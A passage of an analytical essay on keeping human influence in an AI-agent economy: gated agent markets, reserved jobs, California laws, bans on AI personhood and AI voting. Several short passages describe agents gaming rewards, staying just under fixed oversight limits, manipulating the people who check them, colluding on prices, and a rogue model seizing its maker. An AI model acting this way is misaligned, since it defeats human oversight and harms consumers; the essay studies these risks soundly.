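Even with equal budgets, a better agent has an advantage, because it may bid more cleverly or do more with the computing time it wins. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need another way to take part.

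The budgets would give people some economic influence that doesn't depend on their work. But that influence would shrink as the rest of the market grew, unless the issuer raised the budgets just as fast.

People could also direct the market towards public goals. In what Tomašev and colleagues call a mission economy, a public body would choose a goal, such as slowing climate change, and pay agents in the market's currency for contributing to it. This would give people a say in what the machine economy does, as long as they controlled the public body. Governments have tried mission-oriented policies with mixed results, partly because officials pick favourites and progress on one goal can set back another. Agents may add to these problems by finding ways to collect the reward without doing the work.

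Both schemes require a way to identify participants. Otherwise one person could claim a thousand budgets by inventing a thousand users. Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. One existing system uses an iris scan. Agents would carry signed digital certificates. For example, a marketplace could certify that an agent had completed its past sales, and a buyer who trusted the marketplace could check the signature. The follow-up paper proposes tying each agent's identity to a legal owner and requiring agents to put down a deposit before risky jobs, which they would lose if they caused harm.

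The remaining controls apply where the market connects to the outside world. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would have to approve their payments and messages before they go through. Human approval can work for large transactions but not for most payments agents make now. If someone paid $20 an hour spends one minute approving a 10-cent payment, the approval costs 33 cents.

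Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose several levels of oversight. AI monitors would watch all the trading, automated systems would freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts would judge only the hardest or most important cases. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when it became too volatile, as they do on stock exchanges. In their follow-up, they propose keeping some limits secret because they expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit. They also warn that a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its work.

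### A price shock in the electricity market

Trouble could spread from agents to people outside their market. For example, suppose a town has 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity for tomorrow evening and can't get any more. Agents spend $4,000 on electricity for their users, and other households spend $6,000 through an ordinary supplier. If both groups spend these amounts whatever the price, the price is $10,000 divided by 100, or $100 per MWh. The agents get 40 MWh and the other households get 60.

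*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explains how minor news could set off a surge in such a market. Some trading agents treat a weather forecast as a reason to buy, and the price rises slightly. Agents that follow trends then buy too. Trade publications report the rise, which attracts still more buyers. If the agents' spending quadruples to $16,000, the price rises to $220 and the other households can afford only 27 MWh, less than half of what they had before, although nothing has changed in their homes or at the power station.

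A quota of 40 MWh for agents would protect these households completely. The agents would bid their price up to $400 per MWh, while the households kept paying $100. But the power company would earn an extra $300 for every MWh it diverted from households to agents, so it would have a strong reason to cheat or to lobby for a larger quota.

A delay would protect households only from a brief surge in agents' orders. If orders took effect after an hour, and agents could cancel them until then, a surge that agents cancelled within the hour would never affect the households. But if the agents' users really wanted four times as much electricity, the households would still pay $220 after an hour's warning.

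A separate currency would not keep the price down by itself. If agents traded in credits but could exchange any number of them for dollars at a fixed rate, they could turn four times as many credits into four times as many dollars, and the price would still reach $220. The exchange would have to limit how much they could convert. A limit of $4,000 for the evening would keep the price at $100.

Alternatively, the exchange rate could float. Agents could then spend only the dollars that people outside paid for credits, as long as nobody lent them more. If agents bid up prices among themselves, the credit would lose value and the dollar price of electricity would stay the same. But if people bought far more services from agents, the agents would have far more dollars and could outbid those same people for electricity.

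These measures would do little about sellers whose software learned to keep prices high. Darius and colleagues describe how this can happen without any manager agreeing to it. One supplier's software tries a slightly higher price, a rival's software earns more by matching the rise than by undercutting it, and both learn to keep prices high. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) considers electricity especially vulnerable because the same few companies compete repeatedly. Housing may have a similar problem. American lawsuits have accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of using shared data to push rents up. Tenants pay those rents in dollars in the ordinary housing market, so limiting what agents could buy would not have protected them.

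Agents can also help people outside their market. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) describes two homes that each want to run an appliance at the same time. If both do, high demand raises their combined cost to $1,000. If one waits, the total is $800, including $300 for the inconvenience of waiting, but neither home gains by being the one to wait. Agents that learn to take turns can lower the cost. In some cases people without agents benefit most, because they get the lower price and never have to wait. A barrier that kept all price changes inside the agents' market would also block this benefit.

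### Human-only zones and limits on wealth

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to be "economic peers" of humans. They would own property, make agreements and support themselves financially using blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that no single organisation has to run. Xu also recognises that agents could displace people across the professions. Xu's proposed remedies include "human-only" service zones, rising taxes on the surplus that agents generate, and limits on wealth concentration built into the market's software.

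These measures take up a couple of sentences in a paper that is mostly about making agents independent. Xu doesn't say which services the zones would cover, who would keep agents out or how much wealth would be too much. A human-only zone is a kind of reserved domain, like a job closed to machines, and it would be hard to police online. Proof of personhood can show that a human holds an account, but not that the human did the work. A translator in the zone could have an agent translate every document and still charge the human price.

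The limit on wealth conflicts with the rest of Xu's design, which would let an agent create its own identity without permission from a government or sponsor. An agent that reached a limit of $1 million could create nine more identities and hold $10 million. Tying every agent to a legal owner, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would make this much harder, but the agents would no longer be independent. Xu also proposes a more practical control, programming an agent's account so that it can buy some things and not others. For instance, an agent might be able to pay for computing power but not hire people, so that it couldn't pay someone to do what its own safety rules forbid.

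### What anyone has tried

Most of the evidence about agent markets comes from simulations. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents with limited resources and a constant need for energy began to produce, trade and negotiate without economic instructions. This suggests that agents may create markets even if nobody plans them. In the open-source simulation *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), some AI models were easier to manipulate than others, and the differences in performance grew as the market became more complex. The paper leaves markets with both humans and agents to future research.

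The AI company Anthropic tried something closer to equal budgets with real goods in *Project Deal*, where, for a week, agents running on its Claude models bought and sold things for employees in its San Francisco office. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part with $100 each, and Claude interviewed them beforehand about what they wanted to trade and how it should negotiate. The project still differs greatly from Dworkin's auction, because employees also brought their own belongings to sell and had unequal bank balances outside it.

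None of these experiments tests a barrier between an agent market and a human economy. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying one in a small setting, such as a university's electricity grid, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. They acknowledge in a follow-up that many of the controls are not yet fully developed. Xu's human-only zones are at an even earlier stage, since nobody has yet specified what they would be.

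### The pressure to open the market

Meanwhile, companies are building connections between agents and the ordinary economy. Visa, Mastercard and Google have joined the foundation behind x402. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) reports on investment in services for agents that search, text and shop for people. Even if these agents get their own internet, they will use it to buy from people and businesses outside it. Rival AI companies are also writing common rules for how agents communicate, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026). Tomašev and colleagues want common standards too, so that a few companies can't lock agents into their own platforms. Such standards could include identity checks and spending limits, but they also make it easier for agents to trade everywhere.

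A barrier deprives people of whatever they would have gained from the trade it stops, and they lose more as the agents' market gets better at producing what people want. If agents designed a cancer drug, patients would want the approval queue shortened, with good reason, and some would go abroad for the drug. The same is true of Xu's zones, where customers would pay a larger premium for human work as the machine alternative got cheaper.

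In the 1980s China fenced off a new kind of economy, the Shenzhen special economic zone, from the rest of the mainland, and Chinese citizens needed a permit to enter. The zone was a great success, and market reforms spread through the country. The government relaxed the checks and formally abolished the boundary in 2018. Most people in China were better off for the reforms. The boundary around an agent market could be removed in the same way, through a series of sensible decisions, but people would then compete directly with agents that could do their jobs.

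The barrier would also have to tighten as the agents' market grew. If agents spent as much among themselves as people did, a leak of 0.1% of their spending would hardly affect prices outside. If they spent a thousand times as much, the same 0.1% would equal everything people spent, and could double the price of anything in fixed supply.

Whoever runs the registry of agents, the currency exchange and the circuit breakers would have great power over both economies. Tomašev and colleagues warn in their follow-up that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take over that role and use the safety controls as weapons. An elected government might be safer, and its power to close the exchange would give voters influence over the machine economy. But once people relied on agents for their medicine, food and electricity, closing the exchange would hurt them at least as much as it hurt the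 agents.

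## Jobs reserved for people

Governments could also leave people and machines in the same market but forbid machines to do certain jobs. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates named this idea and gave a rough estimate of its size in his essay *The turbulent AI era is here* on 26 August 2026 (Gates, 2026).

### "Human Reserved"

Gates expects AI and robots to take over so much work that many people who lose their jobs will not find others. He proposes that society set some work aside for people even where a machine could do it, and he calls this work "Human Reserved". The phrase reminds him of nature reserves, where people could construct buildings and roads but choose not to because they would lose too much.

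Some of Gates's reasons for reserving jobs for people are economic. A 55-year-old who has spent a lifetime in construction can't be expected to switch to working in a care home and enjoy it. Other reasons concern the person being served. Gates thinks a robot shouldn't tell a patient that they have an incurable disease, even though it could.

Bill Gates told Axios in *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) that people might keep some jobs forever, while other jobs would have temporary protection for workers too late in their careers to start again. AI might enter an occupation over years or decades. In education and mental health care, he expects a mixture, with a person in charge who uses AI to do more. This is like zoning for occupations, with some closed to machines, some mixed and the rest open. The boundaries would differ between countries. Japan has too few young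 people to look after its old people, so it might welcome robot carers that another country bans.

Temporary protection helps the wrong generation, judging by Gates's own forecast. He thinks entry-level and mid-level jobs are most at risk, and he worries most about the young. A rule that keeps a 55-year-old in a factory until retirement does nothing for a 20-year-old who never gets hired. Reserving a task for people is also different from reserving a job. If a hospital has to break terrible news to eight patients a day, and each conversation takes half an hour, one doctor can do all of it in four hours, and machines could do all the other work in the hospital.

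Gates thinks a society might at first reserve up to 40% of jobs for people, which would leave most jobs open to machines. He described this to Axios as "a very extreme form" of the policy and said "that's as high as I can get".

Gates would also tax robots and AI tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies bill for. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off the cost of a robot immediately. Critics say such a tax is inefficient. Gates replies in *Guest essay*, an abridged English version, that an innovative economy can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". According to The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens*, economists were unenthusiastic about his 2017 proposal for a robot tax because they thought it would tax productivity without protecting workers.

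A robot tax of ordinary size would save few jobs. Gates gives the example of a $20-an-hour worker replaced by a $10-an-hour robot. Payroll tax of 7.65% brings the worker's cost to $21.53, so the tax on the robot would have to be about 115% before the employer preferred the worker. If the robot's cost fell to $1 an hour, the tax would have to exceed 2,000%. Gates expects the tax only to slow the change a little and to raise money for retraining and welfare. Keeping people in jobs that machines can do at a fraction of the cost would require a legal ban on using machines for them.

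Gates says he doesn't know who should choose the reserved jobs and by what criteria, how to stop companies from cheating, or what happens to trade when one country lets robots make a product and another doesn't.

### What California enacted

Between June and September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws that keep people in particular jobs or decisions. Two reserve a job for people, one requires a human check, and the fourth, on clinical decisions, does some of both.

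| Law | Signed | What it covers | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly Bill (AB) 2148 | 30 June | Employees and contractors in public schools | Reserved job |
| Senate Bill (SB) 928 | 27 August | California State University faculty | Reserved job |
| AB 1979 | 30 September | Clinical decisions made with the help of AI | Mostly a human check |
| SB 947 | 30 September | Discipline and dismissal at work | Human check |

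The schools law is very short. It defines both a public school employee and a contractor performing services in a public school as "a natural person", the legal term for a human being (GovBuddy, *AB 2148*, 2026). The bill originally included much wider limits on technology in schools and universities, including a ban on making staff use it. Legislators cut these limits because they worried about how the limits would work in practice (Local News Matters, *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans*, 2026).

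The law protects the title of teacher better than it protects teaching jobs. A school that buys an AI tutoring program hasn't employed the program, and the law sets no minimum number of teachers. A school could therefore comply with three teachers and a lot of software instead of thirty teachers, unless a separate rule on class sizes prevented it.

Under the university law, which GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026) reproduces, every faculty member "shall be a person" who meets the trustees' requirements for the post. Faculty includes librarians, counsellors and coaches. The same rule applies to the instructor of record, who is formally responsible for a course. Companies often count as persons in law, so "person" is broader than "natural person", but a company could hardly meet the qualifications for a lecturer. Staff may still use AI tools to help run the university and serve students.

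Nobody had much to lose from this law when it passed. Jobs are much easier to reserve for people before an employer's budget depends on replacing them. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* reports that the university had rarely tried to replace faculty with AI and that no lawmaker had opposed the bill. The state had already passed similar laws for its community colleges in 2024 and 2025, according to Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*.

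The clinical bill's protection for human work got weaker with each draft. The March version banned AI from "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" by licensed health staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). That would have reserved a very large part of medicine for people. By April, the bill allowed AI to inform clinical decisions as long as none rested solely on its output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July, the bill only required hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", according to the board's second *Legislative Analysis* (2026). This wording did not require the professional to exercise that judgment.

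The bill that the legislature passed kept part of the original reserve. According to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), it gives a doctor or nurse the final say and bars health providers from using AI for work that legally requires a licence. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it, arguing that its definition of AI could cover tools already in wide use.

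SB 947 requires human involvement in some decisions to discipline or dismiss workers, but it doesn't reserve any jobs for people. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system for these decisions. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", tell the worker in writing that it did so, and describe the worker's data on request. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, with a penalty of $500 per violation. A union contract can waive the law if the contract offers its own protection from management by algorithm.

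Another of the new laws reserves core legal work, such as drafting briefs, for people by barring lawyers from handing it to AI (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). The state also pays for some human work directly. According to a supporter of a new tax credit for local news, a publisher gets up to $20,000 for each full-time reporter and loses it if software replaces the reporter (Merchant, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026). Taxpayers bear the cost of the credit openly, while the cost of a ban is hidden in the price of whatever the protected workers produce.

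Unions were mainly responsible for getting these laws passed. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 2.3 million members, sponsored or co-sponsored both SB 928 and SB 947. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, partly because it would have burdened firms using "even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. The unions came back a year later with a narrower bill. But their strength comes from members with jobs, so if the jobs reserved for people made up only a small part of the workforce, the unions defending those jobs would shrink too.

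### Petrol pumps

California's laws are too new to show how long a reserved job can last. New Jersey has kept one since 1949, when it banned drivers from pumping their own petrol. Irving Reingold had opened a big self-service station in Hackensack and was selling petrol at 18.9 cents a gallon while his rivals charged 21.9 cents. The rivals persuaded the legislature to outlaw self-service as a fire hazard. The law was meant to protect station owners from a competitor, and it preserved attendants' jobs as a side effect.

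New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has lasted because drivers like it and hardly notice the cost. In a Rutgers-Eagleton poll in 2022, 73% of the state's residents preferred to have someone else fill the tank. An attendant who costs $20 an hour and serves 20 cars in that time adds a dollar to each fill. For decades, low fuel taxes made even that hard to notice by keeping petrol cheaper than in neighbouring states. The ban is also easy to enforce, because anyone can see who is holding the nozzle.

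Oregon followed with its own ban on self-service in 1951, and its voters refused to lift it in 1982. From 2016 the legislature let drivers in thinly populated counties fill their own tanks at night, and from 2018 it let many of them do so at any hour. The state fire marshal suspended the ban early in the pandemic and again during heatwaves. Each exception made it harder to argue that self-service was dangerous, and stations complained that they couldn't find staff. In August 2023 Governor Tina Kotek signed a law ending the ban, though stations in the more populous counties must still staff at least half their pumps.

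Oregon's rule reserving gas pumping for attendants ended partly because too few people wanted the job. New technology was not the cause, since drivers in other states had been using self-service pumps for decades. Such a labor shortage would be unlikely in an economy where machines had taken most other jobs, so the repeal is weaker evidence against reserving jobs for people than it first appears. The emergency exceptions are more worrying, because once a government has suspended such a rule, few people may want it back.

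These bans also had to stop customers from doing the work themselves. A similar rule for AI would face the same problem, since a patient can ask a chatbot about a rash at home and a parent can replace a tutor with an app. California's laws restrict schools, hospitals and employers, but not patients or parents.

### The docks

American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts rely on a contract they won by striking to protect their jobs. About 45,000 workers from their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed 36 ports for three days in October 2024. The employers agreed to raise wages by 62% over six years. The two sides then argued about automation for three months, and President-elect Donald Trump publicly supported the union. Almost 99% of voting members approved the contract in February 2025.

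The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that work without human interaction. Employers can bring in partly automated equipment, but only with protections for jobs. The contract expires on 30 September 2030, and the union will have to negotiate these terms again to keep them.

Dockworkers could get these terms because much trade has to pass through a few places where they work. One contract covers the coast from Maine to Texas, so a shipping company can't avoid it by switching to a nearby port. It can send some cargo through Canada or the Pacific coast, but that takes more time and money. The employers pay the extra cost first, then pass on what they can to buyers of imported goods. Few people mind paying a dollar more for petrol, and they are even less likely to notice the extra cost of a human crane driver in the price of a pair of shoes.

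The union's earlier experience shows that a union can protect its members' income without preserving jobs. When shipping containers arrived, it accepted them in return for payments on each ton of containerised cargo, and dockworkers in New York won a guaranteed annual income in the 1960s. The port had more than 30,000 dockworkers in the 1950s and has a few thousand today. Those who stayed did well, but the agreement did nothing for the tens of thousands who might have worked there later.

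### What 40% of jobs would be worth

The economy did not grow a hundredfold around the reserved jobs at petrol stations and docks. Suppose an economy produces 100 today and workers receive 60 of that, close to their share in the United States. If people keep 40% of the jobs at average pay, they earn 24. Machines produce the remaining 76, and their output then grows a hundredfold to 7,600. Wages from reserved jobs are now 24 out of 7,624, or about 0.3% of output, even though pay in those jobs has not fallen.

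Paying these workers more is affordable. The table shows their share of output at different levels of pay and the tax on machine output needed if the state paid all their wages.

| Pay compared with today | Total reserved wages | Share of output | Tax on machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 24 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 times | 240 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 100 times | 2,400 | 24% | 32% |

A tax of about 3% would be enough to pay every reserved worker ten times today's wage. Maintaining these workers' original share of the economy would take a tax of nearly a third, which is high but no more than many governments collect now.

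The money for reserved jobs has to come from the machine economy. Teachers can pay nurses and nurses can pay childminders, but this only moves money among people in reserved jobs. To buy what machines make, they need customers outside that group or a government that taxes the machine economy. Rich people who own machines might spend heavily on nannies and musicians. AI systems that owned themselves would not need childcare, so they would have to contribute through taxes or through laws that made them hire people.

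These shares use today's prices, which would change. Haircuts have become more expensive compared with televisions because a barber takes about as long as ever while factories have become far more productive. If machine-made goods became a hundred times cheaper compared with human work, 7,600 units of them would cost what 76 cost now, and reserved wages would again make up 24% of spending. In an open market, wages for work that machines can do couldn't rise this way, because, as Restrepo shows, they can't go much above the price of the computing power that would replace the worker. A ban removes this ceiling, so wages in a reserved job can rise with the rest of the economy as long as customers can't do without the service or get it illegally, though every rise gives them more reason to try.

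Even Gates's extreme version of the reserve would leave 60% of jobs to machines, or 96 million of the about 160 million in the United States, and the workers who held them would get nothing from it. Employers could instead divide the reserved work equally among everyone who works now, which would cut the average week from five days to two. This would suit some jobs better than others, since a surgeon who operates two days a week takes as long to train as one who operates five.

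The lost output depends on which jobs a country reserves. If a robot could do a $20-an-hour job for $10, keeping the person costs an extra $10 an hour, or about $20,000 a year. For 64 million jobs, that is $1.3 trillion, around 4% of American output. Even if robots became free, the loss would rise only to the whole wage bill, $2.6 trillion at $20 an hour, while the rest of the economy kept growing.

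This limit applies to what Restrepo calls supplementary work, such as hospitality, which doesn't hold up the rest of the economy. It doesn't apply to bottlenecks. If machines design a thousand new medicines a day and a human reviewer can approve ten, reserving the reviewer's job holds back the other 990. A country that wants to protect jobs without losing much output will therefore reserve the ones that the rest of the economy depends on least.

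### Imports and evasion

Petrol stations, ports, schools and hospitals have to be near the people who use them. A reserved factory job would be much more exposed to foreign competition. If a chair made by people costs $100 and a foreign robot makes the same chair for $60, the government needs a tariff of 67% to keep the human factory open. If the robot's chair falls to $20, the tariff has to be 400%. Even then, the tariff only protects sales at home, because the government can't make foreigners buy the $100 chair.

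Services done in person would be safer, and they are probably a large part of Gates's 40%. But many professional services can be sold across borders. A student who finds human lecturers too expensive might enrol with a foreign university taught by AI, and an American company might buy its legal drafting abroad. Some people could avoid a rule without going abroad, since California's rule for school staff covers only public schools. A rule for the whole occupation would close that gap, but regulators would have to enforce it on every private tutor.

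Countries could agree to reserve the same jobs. They would have good reason to do so in industries where they all export and each fears being undercut. But a uniform list would be difficult, as Japan's need for carers shows, and any country that stayed out of the agreement could sell to all the others.

Employers can also comply with a rule reserving jobs for people while giving machines most of the work. They can split a reserved job into pieces, assign most of them to machines and leave one person with the protected title. They can call the machine a tool, or put one person in charge of a hundred AI systems where a hundred people used to work. The dockworkers' contract addresses some of this because the union bargains over staffing as well as who may hold the job, while California's education laws cover only who may hold it. Counting people is easier than inspecting what they do, and a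 rule requiring one human teacher for every 25 pupils would preserve more jobs than a rule that every teacher must be human.

### When a person only signs

Requiring a human check creates another way round the rules, because the machine can make the decision and a person can sign it. For example, a delivery company's software might recommend dismissing a driver for being late. The manager sees the late deliveries in the log and confirms the dismissal, but the log doesn't show that a bridge was closed that week. SB 947 allows this, because the person may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. An earlier version required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A reviewer who had to investigate might have phoned the driver and learned about the bridge.

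The driver has some protection. If the reviewer finds the system's output misleading or can't confirm it, the company is not allowed to use it. The driver can also ask for the data and may spot the mistake. But the notice comes with the dismissal, and the law provides no appeal against a decision that is merely wrong.

Careful checking can cost a company more than the average penalty for skipping it. Three hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour costs $150. If one violation in five leads to the $500 penalty, skipping the work costs $100 on average. But the company risks more than the fine. Once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has shown that the company used an automated system, the company has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't mainly rely on the system, and a court case can bring punitive damages. Even so, a company could satisfy most of these requirements with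 a form and a signature.

A human reviewer's signature would mean less as machines improve. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and a proper check takes half an hour, a reviewer works for 50 hours to find one mistake. People find it hard to stay alert when mistakes are this rare, and their employer will question whether the checking is worth the time. Eventually a reviewer who disagrees with the system will usually be wrong. At that point it may be reasonable to accept the system's judgment on facts and keep people for questions of value, such as whether a company should dismiss a driver with a sick child for being late.

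People are more likely to check a machine's work properly if they could be penalized for approving a bad decision but not for refusing to approve one. Doctors and nurses have a reason to look closely because they can lose their licences for bad decisions. But Merchant reports that Newsom vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. Other laws may give California nurses some protection for reporting dangerous care. Even so, a nurse who slows the ward down by overruling the software ten times a shift will depend heavily on the hospital's goodwill. If she always agrees, the hospital may blame her for the software's mistakes.

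### Jobs that pay and jobs that decide

Gates gave Axios childcare and jury service as examples of work that clearly suits humans. Childcare could give millions of people an income, but a childminder has no power over how the machine economy develops. An American federal juror gets $50 a day, which is too little to live on, but helps decide whether a person goes to prison or a company pays for the harm it caused. A country could therefore reserve every childcare job without giving people any influence. It could also preserve some human influence by reserving a few thousand seats on juries and boards, even if nearly everyone was out of work.

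Reserved income and reserved decisions would also need different safeguards. For the 40% to live well, safeguards would have to protect the number of jobs and the level of pay, but could leave most decisions to machines. Influence might require only a few posts, provided their holders could stop something important. If people had to approve each new power station, drug or weapon, and had the time and independent advice to refuse, they would affect the machine economy far more than their 0.3% of its output suggests. They would also be at the bottlenecks, where delays do the most harm and the pressure on them to sign without scrutiny would be greatest.

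Dockworkers have influence without formal power to make decisions, because they can stop the cranes. Workers in reserved jobs might hope to do the same on a larger scale. But striking dockworkers are hard to replace today partly because the automated equipment isn't there. In a machine economy, the equipment would be available, and only the law would stop the employer from using it. If a strike by reserved workers closed the hospitals or cut off the food supply, a government could suspend the reserve, as Oregon did for its petrol pumps during a heatwave. The strikers' power would then depend on whether they, and people like them, could still vote that government out.

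## Votes, offices and legal standing reserved for people

Election laws already limit voting to human citizens. Voting gives people wider influence than a reserved job or a reserved valley does, since an elected government can tax, restrict or ban machines wherever its laws apply. Excluding machines from voting also doesn't stop them from producing anything. But people could lose this power if AI systems got the vote, or if elections no longer decided anything important.

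### The states that ruled out AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can have legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, so they can own buildings, sign contracts and go to court. Since 2022 a few American states have passed laws to stop AI systems from gaining the same status.

Idaho was the first state to bar AI from legal personhood. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", while companies and municipalities keep theirs. Utah's law, which took effect in May 2024, bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects, among other things (Utah Code, 2024). Legislators included AI partly because they were worried about other nonhuman entities gaining personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman,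 2026) describes both laws as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood to animals, nature and AI. Idaho's sponsor warned of trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's summary, its new law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. Liebman points out that North Dakota legislators took the ban out of their 2023 law and left only a general definition of "person", although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts the law among the bans. In Oklahoma a bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 and then stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A Kentucky Democrat announced another bill in September 2026.

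The most detailed text is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient", forbid them to marry, and bar them from owning property or serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469*, and it lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year.

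| State | Owning property | Running companies | Public office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho and Utah (in force) | Only people and companies, because an owner must be a legal person | No rule about software that makes a company's decisions | Not mentioned |
| Tennessee (in force) | Only people and companies, because "person" excludes machines | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Ohio (bill) | Only people and companies, in express terms | No AI as officer, director or manager | Not mentioned |

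These laws are mainly about blame. Claggett told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Under the Ohio bill, the owner or user would be responsible for any harm an AI system caused, even if the system had been called "aligned". This would protect people from companies that try to avoid responsibility by blaming their software, but it wouldn't give people new power over the machine economy.

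Public office hardly needed a mention, because other laws already require candidates to be eligible citizens. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republicans, 2026) shows that Tennessee's sponsors still worried about chatbots on ballots. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make all the decisions. His name could lawfully appear on the ballot because he was a person and an eligible voter. He lost badly, but a candidate who won could have kept the same promise without breaking any of the laws in the table.

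### A company with nobody in charge

Companies can be used to get around the rules in the same way, on a much larger scale. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out that these laws don't address whether a non-person can run a corporation. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a new company and lets an AI system make all its decisions. The company can buy land, hire people, lend money and sue its debtors. The AI system controls the land and the money but owns nothing, so nobody has broken Idaho's law. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who thinks Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood the state gives to "autonomous corporations" operated through AI.

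The investor may not even have to remain a member of the company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would let a company with no members continue. The investor could more easily remain as a nominal owner who never interferes.

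Ohio's bill to ban AI managers would not close the gap. It forbids an AI system to hold the post but doesn't require a human to hold it, so one company could still manage another. A human manager might merely sign off on the software's decisions, like the reviewer who confirms a dismissal from the software's own data. If a company's software makes 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, a director who looked at all of them would have about 14 seconds for each. A company could also avoid the rule by incorporating in another state, because American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs.

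Companies could reach this condition without planning to. *machine organizations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will become machine organizations as they automate their own most valuable work. The essay includes a case in which a rogue model seizes control of the company that made it, but control could also pass gradually from managers to software that does their jobs better. Human shareholders could still vote at the annual meeting, but the software would have written the proposals.

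AI-run companies also make reserving votes for people less effective. Since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United* in 2010, American companies have been free to spend as much as they like on political advertising that they don't coordinate with a candidate. A company whose software made every decision would have no vote, but it could spend more on an election than all the voters combined. Reserving votes for people would protect their influence much better if the law also limited what such companies could spend on campaigns.

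### Property without a vote

A legislature that denies property to AI systems also removes one reason they might have to respect people's property. Assadi argues that a machine with savings would want courts to protect everyone's savings, including ours. Under the Ohio bill, whatever an AI system earned would belong to the person or company responsible for it, so the system would have no savings of its own to protect. Nobody could sue the system either, because the bill voids any attempt to hold an AI liable.

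Supporters of the bans could reply that an AI system with money is dangerous in other ways, since it could fund political campaigns or hire people to do what it isn't allowed to do itself. This objection is serious, but the bans don't prevent either of these things as long as an AI system can use a company's money.

The law can grant property rights without granting the right to vote. Liebman describes a "bundle theory", in which legal personhood is a collection of separate rights and duties that the law can grant one at a time. Children, like the immigrants in Salib and Goldstein's example, can own a house but can't vote. A state could let AI systems own things, make contracts and answer lawsuits, and still keep every vote and public office for people. Utah's wording makes this difficult. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or a person who is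 not an individual, so it rules out a status like a company's as well as one like a citizen's.

The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for considering new evidence. It suggests a ten-year limit, or an automatic review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Its claim that the question is closed "permanently" is overstated, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary law by simple majority. For the same reason, these laws give people little long-term security. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) already asks a court to strike down Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

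### Eight trillion voters

If AI systems got the vote on the same terms as people, people would lose control of elections almost at once. With eight trillion AI voters and eight billion human ones, people would have about 0.1% of the votes. Even if they all voted the same way, they would change the result only when the AI voters were almost evenly split.

The number of AI voters could grow extremely fast because software is easy to copy. A program that doubled its copies every hour would go from one voter to more than eight trillion in 43 hours, given enough computers. Human voters take at least 18 years to raise. Whoever trains an AI system can also do far more to shape its preferences than parents can do to control how their children vote.

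A rich supporter could therefore buy an election. Suppose a candidate would lose by 60 million human votes to 40 million. Adding 20 million and one loyal AI voters would reverse the result. If it cost $1 to run each copy for long enough to register and vote, the supporter would spend about $20 million.

### How democracy might take them in

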